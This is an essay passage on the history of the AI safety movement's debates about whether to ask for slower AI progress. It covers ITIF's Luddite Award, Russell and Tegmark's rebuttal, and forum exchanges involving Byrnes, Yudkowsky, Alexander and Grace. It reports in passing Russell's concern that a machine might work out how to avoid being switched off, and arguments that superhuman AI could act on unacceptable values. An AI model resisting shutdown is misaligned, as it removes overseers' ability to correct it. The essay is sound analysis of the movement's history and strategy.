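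ITIF's own account of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, records Atkinson agreeing that people should already be working on safety precautions. He worried that harping on doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds or start a backlash that would halt progress. This resembles the fear of alienating researchers, since both are reasons to soften a warning because of how an audience might react. But Atkinson had in mind legislators and the public, whose reaction could cost AI researchers their funding. He did not suggest that the researchers themselves would turn against safety work.

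Soares replied, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He objected that the world was putting thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year into making machines more capable, and very little into making them conform to humanity's goals. He still said that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal", but granted that press coverage was often sensational and that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator. Soares disclaimed any wish to stop AI even though MIRI, which he directed, was probably the gloomiest organisation working on AI risk. Nobody seems to have asked him whether he would have liked to see AI slow down.

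Russell said that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and that far too little work was being done to prevent that. Powerful machines would need values aligned with human ones, which is hard to arrange when people disagree about values. A machine might also work out how to avoid being switched off. He compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where the damage can become irreversible. He wanted researchers to think about the dangers early enough to change course. That could in principle mean abandoning a line of work, but he did not propose slowing the field.

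Of the panelists, Arkin trusted researchers least. He said "We are an arrogant crew" and argued that policy could not be left to them. After the panel he suggested that AI researchers applying to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic science, should describe the social implications of their technology. He immediately added that this would be "in no ways limiting" and that no ethics panel would review the answers.

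Veloso's views were the closest to Atkinson's. She doubted that anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and she disliked limits on innovation because, she said, every technology carries some risk, even a hair dryer. But ITIF reported that she also asked for more research money to build protections into future AI. She is the most useful panellist for judging the fear of alienating researchers, because she was a working AI researcher who disliked limits but still supported safety research, on a panel that included the head of MIRI. This was only a mild test, though, because she wasn't responding to anyone who wanted to restrict her research. InsideSources noted that none of Atkinson's guests had argued against AI research.

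The panelists' estimates of the time until superhuman AI ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed. This was roughly what the open letter from Puerto Rico had asked for.

### The nominations

ITIF's Luddite Award was a mock prize for obstructing technology. ITIF (2015) had given the first one, for 2014, to states that stopped Musk's company, Tesla, from opening stores to sell cars directly to customers. On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for the second award and invited the public to vote online. The first nominees on the list were "Alarmists, even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", for touting an AI apocalypse. The second were the advocates of a ban on "killer robots".

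Most of the other nominees had made or fought over rules. California's governor had vetoed radio tags in driving licences, Wyoming had effectively outlawed citizen science, and the paper industry was opposing electronic labels. The AI alarmists had mainly given interviews and signed a letter. Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, reports that ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Musk and Hawking did not obviously fit that definition, and Atkinson criticised them more for the effects of what they said than for what they were seeking.

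He thought that fully autonomous machines, if they ever came, were "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)", so it was premature to worry. He also argued that doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support more funding. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes his conclusion that the campaign could dry up money for AI research, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He asked which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

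The phrase about control and enabling implies that safety and capabilities compete for one budget, an impression FLI had tried hard to avoid by describing safety as part of the field. Atkinson also wrongly described Nick Bostrom as arguing that superintelligent machines would "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Bostrom was concerned about badly specified goals, not malice.

The "killer robots" entry differs because those nominees had asked for something to stop. In July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Musk and Hawking signed that one too. Asking that nobody build a certain kind of AI system comes close to advocating a slowdown in a dangerous part of AI. Gizmodo Australia reported Atkinson's objection that such weapons would reduce the risk to soldiers and might even reduce civilian deaths, if programmers could make them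 engage only enemy combatants.

Thousands of AI researchers signed the weapons letter, which supported a ban on one use of their own technology, and there is no sign that they resented FLI for proposing it. But the ban would have left nearly all of them free to continue their research, so their support doesn't show that they would have tolerated a request to slow down.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

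On 24 December Russell and Tegmark published an answer to three claims that they found in ITIF's report.

Russell and Tegmark called it bizarre to label the movement's supporters Luddites and "AI detractors", since thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the two open letters. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had also seen that superhuman machines could be a problem. They argued that if those two were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, the word had lost its meaning. They wrote that the movement aimed "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation" by keeping AI beneficial. As evidence, they cited Musk's $10 million for safety research and a further $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation.

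Atkinson's critics rejected the claim that an arms race in autonomous weapons is nothing to worry about and that trying to stop it would hurt AI and national security. They compared the researchers who had signed the weapons letter to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences later flourished, and President Nixon had stressed that the biological ban would not harm American security. They added that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to "hide potential risks to humanity" to protect their funding.

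**Long-term safety research is unnecessary and may reduce AI funding.** Russell and Tegmark answered that when superhuman AI would arrive was a scientific question open to debate, with researchers' estimates ranging from never to not very far off. They considered it prudent to start work on the hardest safety problems, which might take decades to solve, even if the answers were not needed for decades. Against Atkinson, they argued that a lack of answers could slow AI research, because a failure like the "Flash Crash", the sudden stock market plunge of 2010, could dent public confidence. On funding, they said that AI was attracting more investment than ever.

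Russell and Tegmark's statement about continuation goes further than FLI's earlier silence. If they had privately hoped for slower progress, they could have said only that the movement was not asking for it. Instead, they made the continuation of AI research part of the movement's purpose, and in their remark about the Flash Crash they treated a slowdown as a harm that safety research would prevent. They may have believed this, as Tegmark's comments to GeekWire in 2017 suggest. It was also the most useful reply to a critic who was calling them Luddites in front of policymakers. The text fits either explanation, and it contains no hint that they feared upsetting researchers, whom they cite throughout as allies.

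Russell and Tegmark's complaint about hiding risks is in some tension with the usual case for keeping quiet about a slowdown. If scientists should not conceal a danger to protect their funding, it is hard to see why safety advocates should conceal a proposed remedy to keep researchers' goodwill. Someone could reply that the public needs to know about a danger, whereas choosing which remedy to push is ordinary tactics. Russell and Tegmark didn't have to settle this, because they denied wanting a slowdown.

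They were slightly unfair to Atkinson on the third point, since he had told the June panel that he supported funding for safety. The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted AI research to continue and to include some work on safety. Both also treated slower progress as a bad outcome, and nobody in the exchange argued that it might be good. They disagreed about whether public warnings or a lack of safety research was more likely to slow progress.

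### The winner, and the reaction

On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote, a clear lead among ten candidates. The announcement did not give the number of votes, and the voters were self-selected participants in an online poll. The result is therefore very weak evidence of public opinion and no evidence of what AI researchers thought.

In the same announcement, Atkinson conceded much of Russell and Tegmark's first point. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not", he said of Musk and Hawking, and called them pioneers. He said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research. But he accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI, and said that remarks like Musk's about "summoning the demon" set the field back.

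Safety advocates were called Luddites even though they had not asked for a slowdown. If they had kept quiet about slowing AI partly to escape that label, their restraint did not fully work. But asking for a slowdown might have hurt them more. Because the accusation was inaccurate, Russell and Tegmark could easily answer it, and Atkinson ended up saying that the people he gave the prize to were not Luddites. He would have had no reason to concede this to a group that was demanding a halt.

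The inaccuracy also helped them with the press, where most commentators thought the award was silly. Maynard (2015), in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, objected that voicing concerns about a technology is different from smashing it. VentureBeat took the nomination as a sign that American technology orthodoxy had become so hard-line that even a hint of restriction made someone an enemy of the future. In April 2016 the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack complained in WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* that political belligerence was entering scientific debate. She argued that caution could encourage innovation, as doubts about nuclear power had kept research on renewable energy alive.

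The most developed criticism is in a post on ACM Ubiquity's blog. Its author compared the Luddite Award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful spending, often on government-supported research. According to Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, those awards made people afraid of public humiliation and so less willing to take the risks that discovery needs. The post's author shared some of ITIF's impatience with exaggerated fears, but thought its insults would provoke more resistance than they overcame. He also noted that ITIF's awards had so far attracted little attention.

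Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, found the label ridiculous and a hindrance to discussion, but thought that apocalyptic open letters fed public fears when AI was nowhere near having the powers they described. Patel took the award to be aimed at the weapons letter. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, likewise counted that letter's signatories among the winners, though ITIF had nominated the campaign against killer robots separately. Journalists blurred the difference between warning about AI and asking for a ban, as they had with the letter from Puerto Rico.

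These critics and defenders were mostly journalists and essayists. The fear of alienation concerns machine learning researchers, and none appears here attacking safety research because of the controversy. A year later Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both impatient with talk of AI risk, still accepted FLI's invitation to Asilomar. But the award got so little notice that many researchers may never have heard of it, so their calm is weak evidence that they would have stayed calm during a more prominent quarrel.

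### Atkinson's report on AI myths

Atkinson returned to the subject in June 2016 with *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016), in which he tried to refute five beliefs about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and perhaps exterminate humanity. He was now arguing against a much larger group, most of whom had no interest in superintelligence. He feared that their stories would soon pass for truth and that policymakers would then try to slow AI. In July he made the same argument in the Huffington Post (Atkinson, 2016), just before a White House discussion of AI's social and economic effects and that year's IJCAI conference.

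He responded to the fear of extermination by saying that people would be lucky to get machines clever enough "to make us a sandwich". He argued that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress outside deep learning was modest, and that machines and minds were completely different systems. Even if people built machines with human-level intelligence, he said, the machines would stay under human control "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe".

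That last step assumes away safety researchers' fear that developers might build such a system without knowing whether it was safe, or while wrongly believing that it was. If Atkinson had demanded what he assumed developers would do, that would also count as slowdown advocacy under AI Impacts' broad definition. He could accept such a requirement comfortably because he expected the market to enforce it without slowing development.

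He recommended that governments adopt an "innovation principle" in place of the precautionary principle. Under it, they would assume that AI will be fundamentally good and deal with risks if and when they arise, "rather than slowing the technology". He also wanted them to spend significantly more on AI research, including research to make AI safer, more secure and more transparent. Although he had ridiculed the fear of extermination and had less reason than an AI researcher to care about safety research, he asked for much of what the open letter had requested.

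Atkinson thanked two AI veterans, Rodney Brooks of MIT and Roger Schank, for their input. Brooks, a roboticist, supplied a quotation about how people "grossly overestimate the capabilities of machines". This is the closest connection between ITIF's campaign and the field of AI. It shows that some AI scientists thought the fears were foolish, which was already clear from the AAAI panel of 2008–09, but it doesn't show that a call for slower progress had turned them against safety work.

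### Whether alarm reduced AI funding

Atkinson's prediction about money can be checked against the figures for worldwide corporate investment in AI in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which include acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings. The total was $19.0 billion in 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings. It grew by about a third in each of the next two years, to $25.4 billion in 2015 and $33.8 billion in 2016, and then by nearly 60 percent, to $53.7 billion in 2017. By 2025 it had reached $581.7 billion.

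Atkinson was concerned more with legislators than with companies, as his question about the godfather of a doomsday technology showed, so public research money is the better test. The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. The Trump White House later reported that this spending had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015.

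*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 White House report, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government ought to do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended a steady increase in AI research, especially basic research, and quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Public alarm had not, at that point, led Washington to stop funding AI or to restrain the technology.

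Funding rose, but it might have grown even faster without the alarm. AI was beginning to work commercially, which could have hidden a modest loss. Still, Russell and Tegmark were right about the direction of funding. Atkinson had warned that it might dry up, and nothing like that happened.

They were less accurate about their favourite example, a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the research organisation that Musk and others had just founded. They called it arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. The billion dollars was a pledge, and OpenAI (2024) later disclosed that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that, at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing counsel pressed him on how much he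 had given.

Even the smaller sum counts against Atkinson's theory, because the most famous of the people he called alarmists had responded to the danger partly by funding more AI research, at an organisation that became one of the world's leading AI developers. Russell and Tegmark cited OpenAI as reassurance that concern about AI would not hold the field back. People who thought AI was already moving too fast had reason to find that discouraging.

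## The argument against antagonising researchers, in forum posts and essays to 2022

AI safety advocates were franker with one another than with policymakers or journalists. On internet forums, some said outright that they should not call for slower AI because doing so would turn machine learning researchers against them. FLI's organisers left no equally direct statement on record.

### An early exchange about slowing research

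In an early discussion of AI policy on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money, one participant said bluntly that any method of slowing AI would probably antagonise most AI researchers while slowing them very little. Making allies of them seemed more valuable to the participant, because more of their research would then take safety into account.

A second participant agreed and predicted how opinion would shift. Researchers' views of AI safety at the time ranged from thinking it stupid but harmless to thinking it important while carrying on with their own work. If they learned that safety advocates wanted to slow them down, the scornful ones would start to care, because people they considered idiots were now trying to stop their research. Those who had been sympathetic would stop supporting a movement that was working against them. The fear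 of alienating researchers depends on their going from resenting a request to slow down to rejecting the cause of AI safety, and the participant gave no example of this happening.

The same person added that anyone who wanted to slow AI would hide it, and certainly wouldn't argue for it on a public forum. They compared this to living in a totalitarian state, where people who talk openly about toppling the regime end up in a gulag. If they were right, the shortage of public calls for a slowdown is very weak evidence that few people privately wanted one.

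A third participant found the gulag comparison needlessly offensive to the people who would have to solve the problems of AI safety. In this participant's view, AI researchers were scientists, not tyrants. They knew the history of destructive technophobia, such as the opposition to genetically modified crops, and could understandably mistake someone worried about AI for another technophobe. Even Bostrom, who had written a great deal about the benefits of AI, might be mistaken for one.

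This participant still opposed trying to slow AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to anyone's feelings. They argued that slower progress was not obviously safer. Faster progress would shorten the time the world was exposed to other dangers, and powerful AI might arrive while there was less computing hardware for it to use, which could make the change less abrupt. Someone who put the odds at 60 to 40 that one direction was better, with equal stakes either way, should expect only a fifth of the benefit they would expect if they were certain (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Safety research was also so much smaller than AI research as a whole that the same effort would make at least hundreds of times more difference to it. The participant therefore saw no sense in putting safety research at risk to change the speed of AI research.

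Another participant used the point about size to argue the opposite. If spreading norms of caution cut a $10 billion field by one percent, it would remove $100 million of research, whereas growing a $1 million safety field tenfold would add only $9 million. The reply was that research has diminishing returns because the first few million dollars pay for the easiest discoveries, so going from $1 million to $10 million matters much more than going from $10,001 million to $10,010 million.

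That is a decent argument for spending the next dollar on safety research, but it doesn't show that asking for a slowdown would harm safety research. If researchers didn't much mind being asked, advocates could do both. The case for silence depended on the second participant's prediction, which was the least supported part of the argument.

### Byrnes and Yudkowsky

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expressed the fear in words that AI Impacts later quoted as typical. He thought trying to slow research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would be "massively counterproductive", since AI researchers would come to see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

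Byrnes predicted that a campaign would gain no time and that it would lose goodwill. The first prediction matters a lot to his argument, because if a campaign is bound to fail, even a slight loss of goodwill makes it a mistake. The argument therefore doesn't require showing that researchers would react strongly.

According to AI Impacts, Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar worry, that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top AI labs. This goes further than Byrnes's worry, since a person can spread fear without asking anyone to slow down. It is also a little surprising from Yudkowsky, who in 2013 had wanted MIRI to do the research itself. By the time he was worrying about the labs, they were building the most capable systems instead of MIRI.

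Yudkowsky also doubted that a delay would last. He did not know how to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in close to the best plausible case. He thought a public campaign might backfire if people did not react as its organisers hoped. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

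Some people applied the same reasoning to criticism. One forum commenter objected that a post prompted by a Yudkowsky Twitter thread seemed likely to antagonise OpenAI and Elon Musk. The commenter argued that OpenAI's cooperation with safety advocates mattered a great deal, and that Musk might be among the largest private funders of AI research. Careful criticism, in the commenter's view, would damage relations about as much as a careless remark but had a better chance of achieving something.

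Another commenter granted that telling people who like building AI to stop might make enemies of them, but asked how often this had happened. The movement's prominent enemies seemed to have other grievances, and the commenter gave the example of a critic put off by a discussion of race and IQ. The researcher put off by Yudkowsky's apparent crankishness is a similar case. Safety advocates who wanted to keep researchers' goodwill could have worried about habits like these first.

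### The April 2022 discussion

In April 2022 a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argued that pessimists about AI were behaving strangely. The writer, who was posting from Israel, compared their situation with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay the programme through sanctions, sabotage and persuading scientists to defect, because every year without an Iranian bomb is valuable. Many people on the forum thought advanced AI would be worse than an Iranian bomb and had little hope for safety research, yet they put almost no effort into persuading researchers at companies like DeepMind to stop. The writer wanted outreach and nonviolent resistance, and was surprised to learn informally that such ideas were close to taboo.

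The author had also tried this with EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that was building large language models and releasing them to the public. The author joined its online chat, told members that they were shortening the time left to make AI safe, and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing one of their technical advances had been a mistake, and that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool things. Soon afterwards the group did more alignment research with its models, as it had already suggested it would. The author didn't know whether the conversation had made any difference.

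In this case, someone told AI developers directly that their work was dangerous, and the developers didn't turn against safety research. But EleutherAI's members already believed that advanced AI was a serious danger, so they could really only dispute whether their own work was dangerous. One reader warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those beliefs, and that accusing them of hastening everyone's death would go badly. The author accepted that each company would need a different approach.

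Byrnes replied with an imagined conversation in which a pessimist curses a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse and the researcher tells the pessimist to get lost. He thought the damage would last, because the researcher would be "far more inclined to ignore and reject future outreach efforts", even much better ones, having already heard the argument and found it stupid. He argued that safety advocates should treat capabilities researchers as future allies and win them over gently. He also objected that sabotage would attract people who enjoy sabotaging enemies, who were not the people the movement needed.

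Byrnes might have made the leading researchers stop if he could, at least until safety research had advanced further. But he expected good teaching, patient argument and more rigorous research to do more than confrontation to bring about such a pause. He accepted bluntness with people who already believed in the danger, which he thought was probably why the EleutherAI conversation went well.

His imagined pessimist opens with an insult, so the scene is a better argument against rudeness than against asking. A researcher might react differently to a courteous proposal that applied to every company. Byrnes's remark about regulation covers that case, but he only predicts the hostility, without describing how it would come about.

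One participant in the discussion also admitted to tactical silence. The participant denied that the subject was taboo, having discussed it with various people for about five years, but had for years argued against a slowdown, mainly by comparing AI with climate change. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. They would find it much harder if climatology did not exist and the only recognised experts on the effects of burning oil were petroleum engineers and oil executives. AI was in roughly that position, in the participant's view, because the people who understood it best were building it. Safety advocates therefore had to convince the industry without antagonising it, so they should not call for bans, "at least not yet".

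This participant had changed their mind for two reasons. Their median forecast for advanced AI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to persuade an industry, and that is slow. They also no longer relied on the assumption that restrictions would get easier to win as the danger became more obvious.

Others did feel something like a taboo. One described the fear of making enemies of powerful groups as a core part of effective altruist culture, an unwritten rule that everybody enforced without discussing it, and gave Byrnes's comment as an example. The author conceded that "taboo" was too strong. But five years of talk among acquaintances, and so little in public, roughly matches what the earlier participant had predicted of people who wanted a slowdown and knew it was unpopular.

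Advocates may have had another reason for discretion. A participant who knew something of AI policy work suggested that people in that field hoped to become the experts governments would turn to in a crisis, and that officials would trust them less if they had stirred up grassroots campaigns. On this account, advocates were mainly afraid of alienating civil servants rather than machine learning researchers.

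### "The Broader Fossil Fuel Community"

Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022) is the fullest public account of the argument. In 2015, Alexander had agreed with sceptics that anybody demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. By 2022, the question readers most often asked him about AI safety was why the movement didn't do more to oppose AI companies.

Under the heading "The Broader Fossil Fuel Community", Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists saw themselves as a single community. Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI was like this, because two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI,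 the two companies doing most to advance AI.

Alexander gave the obvious defence of the arrangement, which is that building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing are complementary jobs, and nobody expects safety engineers to campaign against Boeing. But this defence works less well for people who believe that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that delay is the best hope. These people had reason to copy the environmentalists. Alexander ruled out anything violent or illegal, and suggested glaring a little at friends who went into capabilities research, or pressing for regulation that would hamstring the industry as it had nuclear power in the United States.

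He explained the closeness partly through history. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind. Musk and others presented OpenAI as a way to protect humanity. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, and much of its funding came from people who worried about AI risk. Safety advocates had therefore created and invested in the leading companies, and were now wondering whether to oppose them.

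Shaming such companies would do most damage to those that responded to it, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead would pass to companies like Facebook that cared less. Alexander asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and said that he had made the dates up. China was a separate objection. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) makes a related complaint, that critics were over-targeting OpenAI because its public products and statements gave them more to criticise than other labs did.

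Unlike the fear of alienating researchers, this objection can hold even if nobody takes offence. If the managers of a careful company welcome the criticism and slow down, the company still loses its lead. A rule binding every company would avoid this problem, at least within one country, but it might still offend researchers.

### What a campaign might cost

Alexander then treated the relationship as an alliance that safety advocates could keep or betray, and described three things they might lose by betraying it. Katja Grace answered much of this in a December essay on slowing AI that she wrote for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

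Alexander began with the companies' own safety teams, which he insisted were not just for show. He said that they did good work, and that the companies funded them well and let them study the newest models because the companies liked AI safety. If advocates openly fought AI development, he argued, they might lose the teams, the funding and the access.

Grace doubted that friendly people inside the companies were worth so much. The usual argument for AI risk is that a superhuman system will act on its own values, which will be unacceptable. If so, the sentiments of whoever switches it on hardly matter. She thought people overrated having someone who shares their values do a dangerous thing, though she admitted that the world is messier than this and that she would still give a lot to be in the room.

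Her answer applies more to influence than to research. Someone testing a safety method on the latest model learns something useful whatever the company's managers think of it, and an outsider without access may learn much less. But companies have their own reasons to employ safety researchers, since customers want products that follow instructions. Alexander doesn't explain why a company would stop employing them because people outside it were campaigning for regulation. Campaigning would more plausibly threaten research with no commercial use and outsiders' access to unreleased models.

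The second harm, to recruitment, is the plainest form of the fear of alienating researchers. AI safety needs AI researchers, and most of those not already working on it were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects. Alexander judged that they felt neutral or positive about safety. But they generally like AI research, and if advocates tried as hard as they could to prevent it, these people might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. Advocates could perhaps still convert a few, but it would be harder.

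Grace thought this got researchers wrong. They presumably didn't want to destroy the world, and many of them, judging partly by her own survey, agreed that AI was a serious risk. Pushing for caution therefore meant cooperating with many of them, perhaps most. She also suspected that immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the safety movement, especially on Twitter, which would give advocates a gloomy impression of everyone else.

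However, a researcher who puts the risk at five percent may want more safety research and still think a slowdown foolish, unworkable or bad for their career. Grace's point makes it less likely that such a person would regard safety advocates as mad or malicious, which is a good part of what Byrnes had feared, but they might still resent being asked to slow down. Alexander's comparison with oilmen also has a weakness, since few oilmen think oil might kill their own children, while a good number of AI researchers thought AI might kill theirs.

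Third, Alexander hoped that companies would agree to stopgap measures. He knew of one team trying to get everybody to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Companies might also help to write regulation, which would suit them if the rules kept out smaller rivals. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had talked of pausing the push for better performance as superintelligence got close, so that the world's best minds could analyse the systems in detail. Other friendly companies might join him.

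Much of what Alexander wanted to protect would itself slow AI. A pause near the end, agreed among friendly companies, would slow it when that mattered most, and publication rules would slow the spread of results until then. His argument is therefore about whether to ask for a slowdown now or later. Keeping quiet makes sense if the companies will keep their informal promises, but Alexander was unsure how far DeepMind's early ideals had survived under Google, which had been reducing the lab's autonomy.

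Grace complained that people who heard "slow down AI" tended to picture industrial sabotage or terrorism, when much duller measures would count. She gave examples such as encouraging companies to agree on when they would pause deployment, moving researchers and money from building very large, poorly understood models to understanding them, and organising researchers who already thought their work might be deadly. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Several of these measures need the companies' cooperation, so she and Alexander were closer to agreement here than the argument about betrayal suggests.

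One reader of Grace's essay argued for small requests on practical grounds. Most AI companies gave almost nothing to safety, so asking them to give up a profitable technology was far out of proportion to their interest in it. It would be much easier to get them to fund research that might demonstrate the danger, or to let outsiders test their models. The results could later persuade people who had rejected a slowdown when the case for it was speculative.

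### Punishment and betrayal

Alexander had borrowed "cooperate" and "defect" from game theory, where a defector profits by exploiting a partner's trust. Grace objected to calling requests for slower progress "defection". She accepted that people who control AI development might well react badly to such requests, but thought the honest description of that worry was "we might get punished". The word "defection" implied that the people asking for caution were doing something immoral. In her view, asking AI researchers to be careful violated no moral right of theirs, because they had no right to endanger the world. She found it odd to call safety advocates cooperative for hiding what they wanted and developers cooperative for going ahead.

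She added that safety advocates who talk of betrayal could cause the hostility they warn against. If someone described every evening with friends as cheating on their partner, the partner might reasonably start to feel hurt by a harmless activity. Researchers who keep hearing safety advocates call regulation a betrayal may likewise come to see it as one.

Her distinction gives advocates less reason to feel guilty, but those who expect punishment still have to decide whether the campaign is worth it. Alexander could accept her correction with very little change to his argument, since the three harms he lists are all punishments of this kind. But people tend to stop thinking about an option once they see it as a betrayal. If they see it instead as something that would be punished, they may go on to ask how severe the punishment would be and who would impose it.

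Grace's third reply followed from that last question: "we" in these arguments usually meant the AI safety community. Most people in the world don't belong to that community and have just as much at stake, so some of them could campaign even if a campaign by the community itself would wreck its relations with researchers. She thought it was a huge oversight to give up on slowing AI altogether because one small group was badly placed to ask for it.

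A division of labour like this is common in politics, where a moderate group can negotiate while a more radical one protests. It would have protected safety researchers only if AI researchers could tell the groups apart. The Luddite Award gives some reason to doubt this, because some journalists confused the people ITIF called alarmists with the campaign against autonomous weapons.

The safety movement had also done little to prepare outsiders for the job. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the movement had traditionally excluded the public "by design", preferring to deal with researchers, executives and policymakers behind closed doors. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI to return to academia, complained in the discussion of Grace's essay that LessWrong readers had responded poorly to the idea of working with outsiders. Other readers called this unfair, arguing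 that the field of AI governance rested on the assumption that people outside the forum could understand the risk. But governance specialists mostly spoke to officials, while Grace meant anyone. She had never had trouble explaining AI risk to strangers, including a driver in Santiago and a make-up artist who was already ranting about it.

Some readers were not persuaded. One argued that trying to slow AI made a person an enemy of the entire industry, while speeding up safety research did not, so safety research should be the default whenever doubling its speed was easier than halving the speed of AI. After hints in the same thread that advocates could lose their jobs or worse, another reader demanded to know what exactly would happen, and whether somebody would arrest them for protesting outside DeepMind or pay reporters to write mean articles. People in these discussions were typically much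 surer that researchers would retaliate than of how they would do it.

Alexander had called the case for betraying the companies "pretty slim", and people understandably took him to be a spokesman against slowing AI, which made him uncomfortable. By September 2022 he was saying that he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions, and that he wasn't sure Grace disagreed with him. Alexander (2023), in *Open Thread 268*, asked people to stop citing him as an authority against a slowdown. "I'm not against it", he wrote. He had been tired of essays that demanded slower AI without specifics, won general agreement and led to nothing, and now people calling for a slowdown were blaming the inaction on his opposition.

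His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea of a taboo. If somebody was publishing such an essay every few weeks and everyone agreed with it, then by 2022 people could raise the subject, at least among themselves. A LessWrong reviewer later recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time of Grace's essay, and thought the essay had probably been very influential. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay appeared, so many people were changing their minds about AI that winter for other reasons.

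### A shared hope for what AI would bring

Safety advocates and machine learning researchers may also have stayed close because they wanted the same thing. Many advocates hoped for advanced AI as keenly as the people building it. They expected it to cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps greatly lengthen human life, and they thought safety research was needed to secure those benefits. People who feel this way would have little wish to slow AI even if machine learning researchers supported doing so.

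Grace had heard versions of this in conversation. Some said a decades-long delay might matter very little to posterity but could mean that people now alive died just before a technology that would have saved them. Others were grateful for what technology had already done and found it painful to be even superficially on the side of the Luddites. Some thought working out how to build a mind was among the most interesting projects ever, and wanted to take part. Others disliked obstructing other people's work.

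She listed these as less respectable motives, alongside the official arguments about races and alliances, and was unsure how much they explained. One reader was more confident. This reader had concluded in 2020 that nobody should build a technology that might end humanity until someone had proved it safe, but found little support for that view among effective altruists or on LessWrong, and decided this was mostly because of what people wanted from the future. Another reader wondered how many forum members liked fast progress because it kept proving them right.

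The fear of alienation and the shared hope can both lead an advocate to praise AI's benefits, ask for safety research and not mention a slowdown. The two motives are easier to distinguish when advocates speak among themselves. Somebody who is silent out of fear will say in private that they would slow AI if they could. Byrnes said this in his remark about a magic wand, and the participant who had opposed calling for bans "at least not yet" clearly implied it. An advocate motivated by the shared hope will say that they don't want a slowdown at all. Tegmark called slowing technology "perhaps undesirable", and the participant who objected to the gulag comparison stressed AI's benefits and opposed trying to slow it.

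Some people in the movement evidently feared alienating researchers, some hoped AI would arrive soon, and some felt both, though we can't tell from the forums how many there were of each. The hope would have made the fear easier to believe, since people who half wanted AI soon had little reason to scrutinise a convenient argument against delaying it. Grace described something like this as a "can't do attitude": people who were enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties in alignment research treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject.

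### How much goodwill a delay is worth

Neither side said how many recruits it would be worth losing to gain a given delay. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how one might calculate this.

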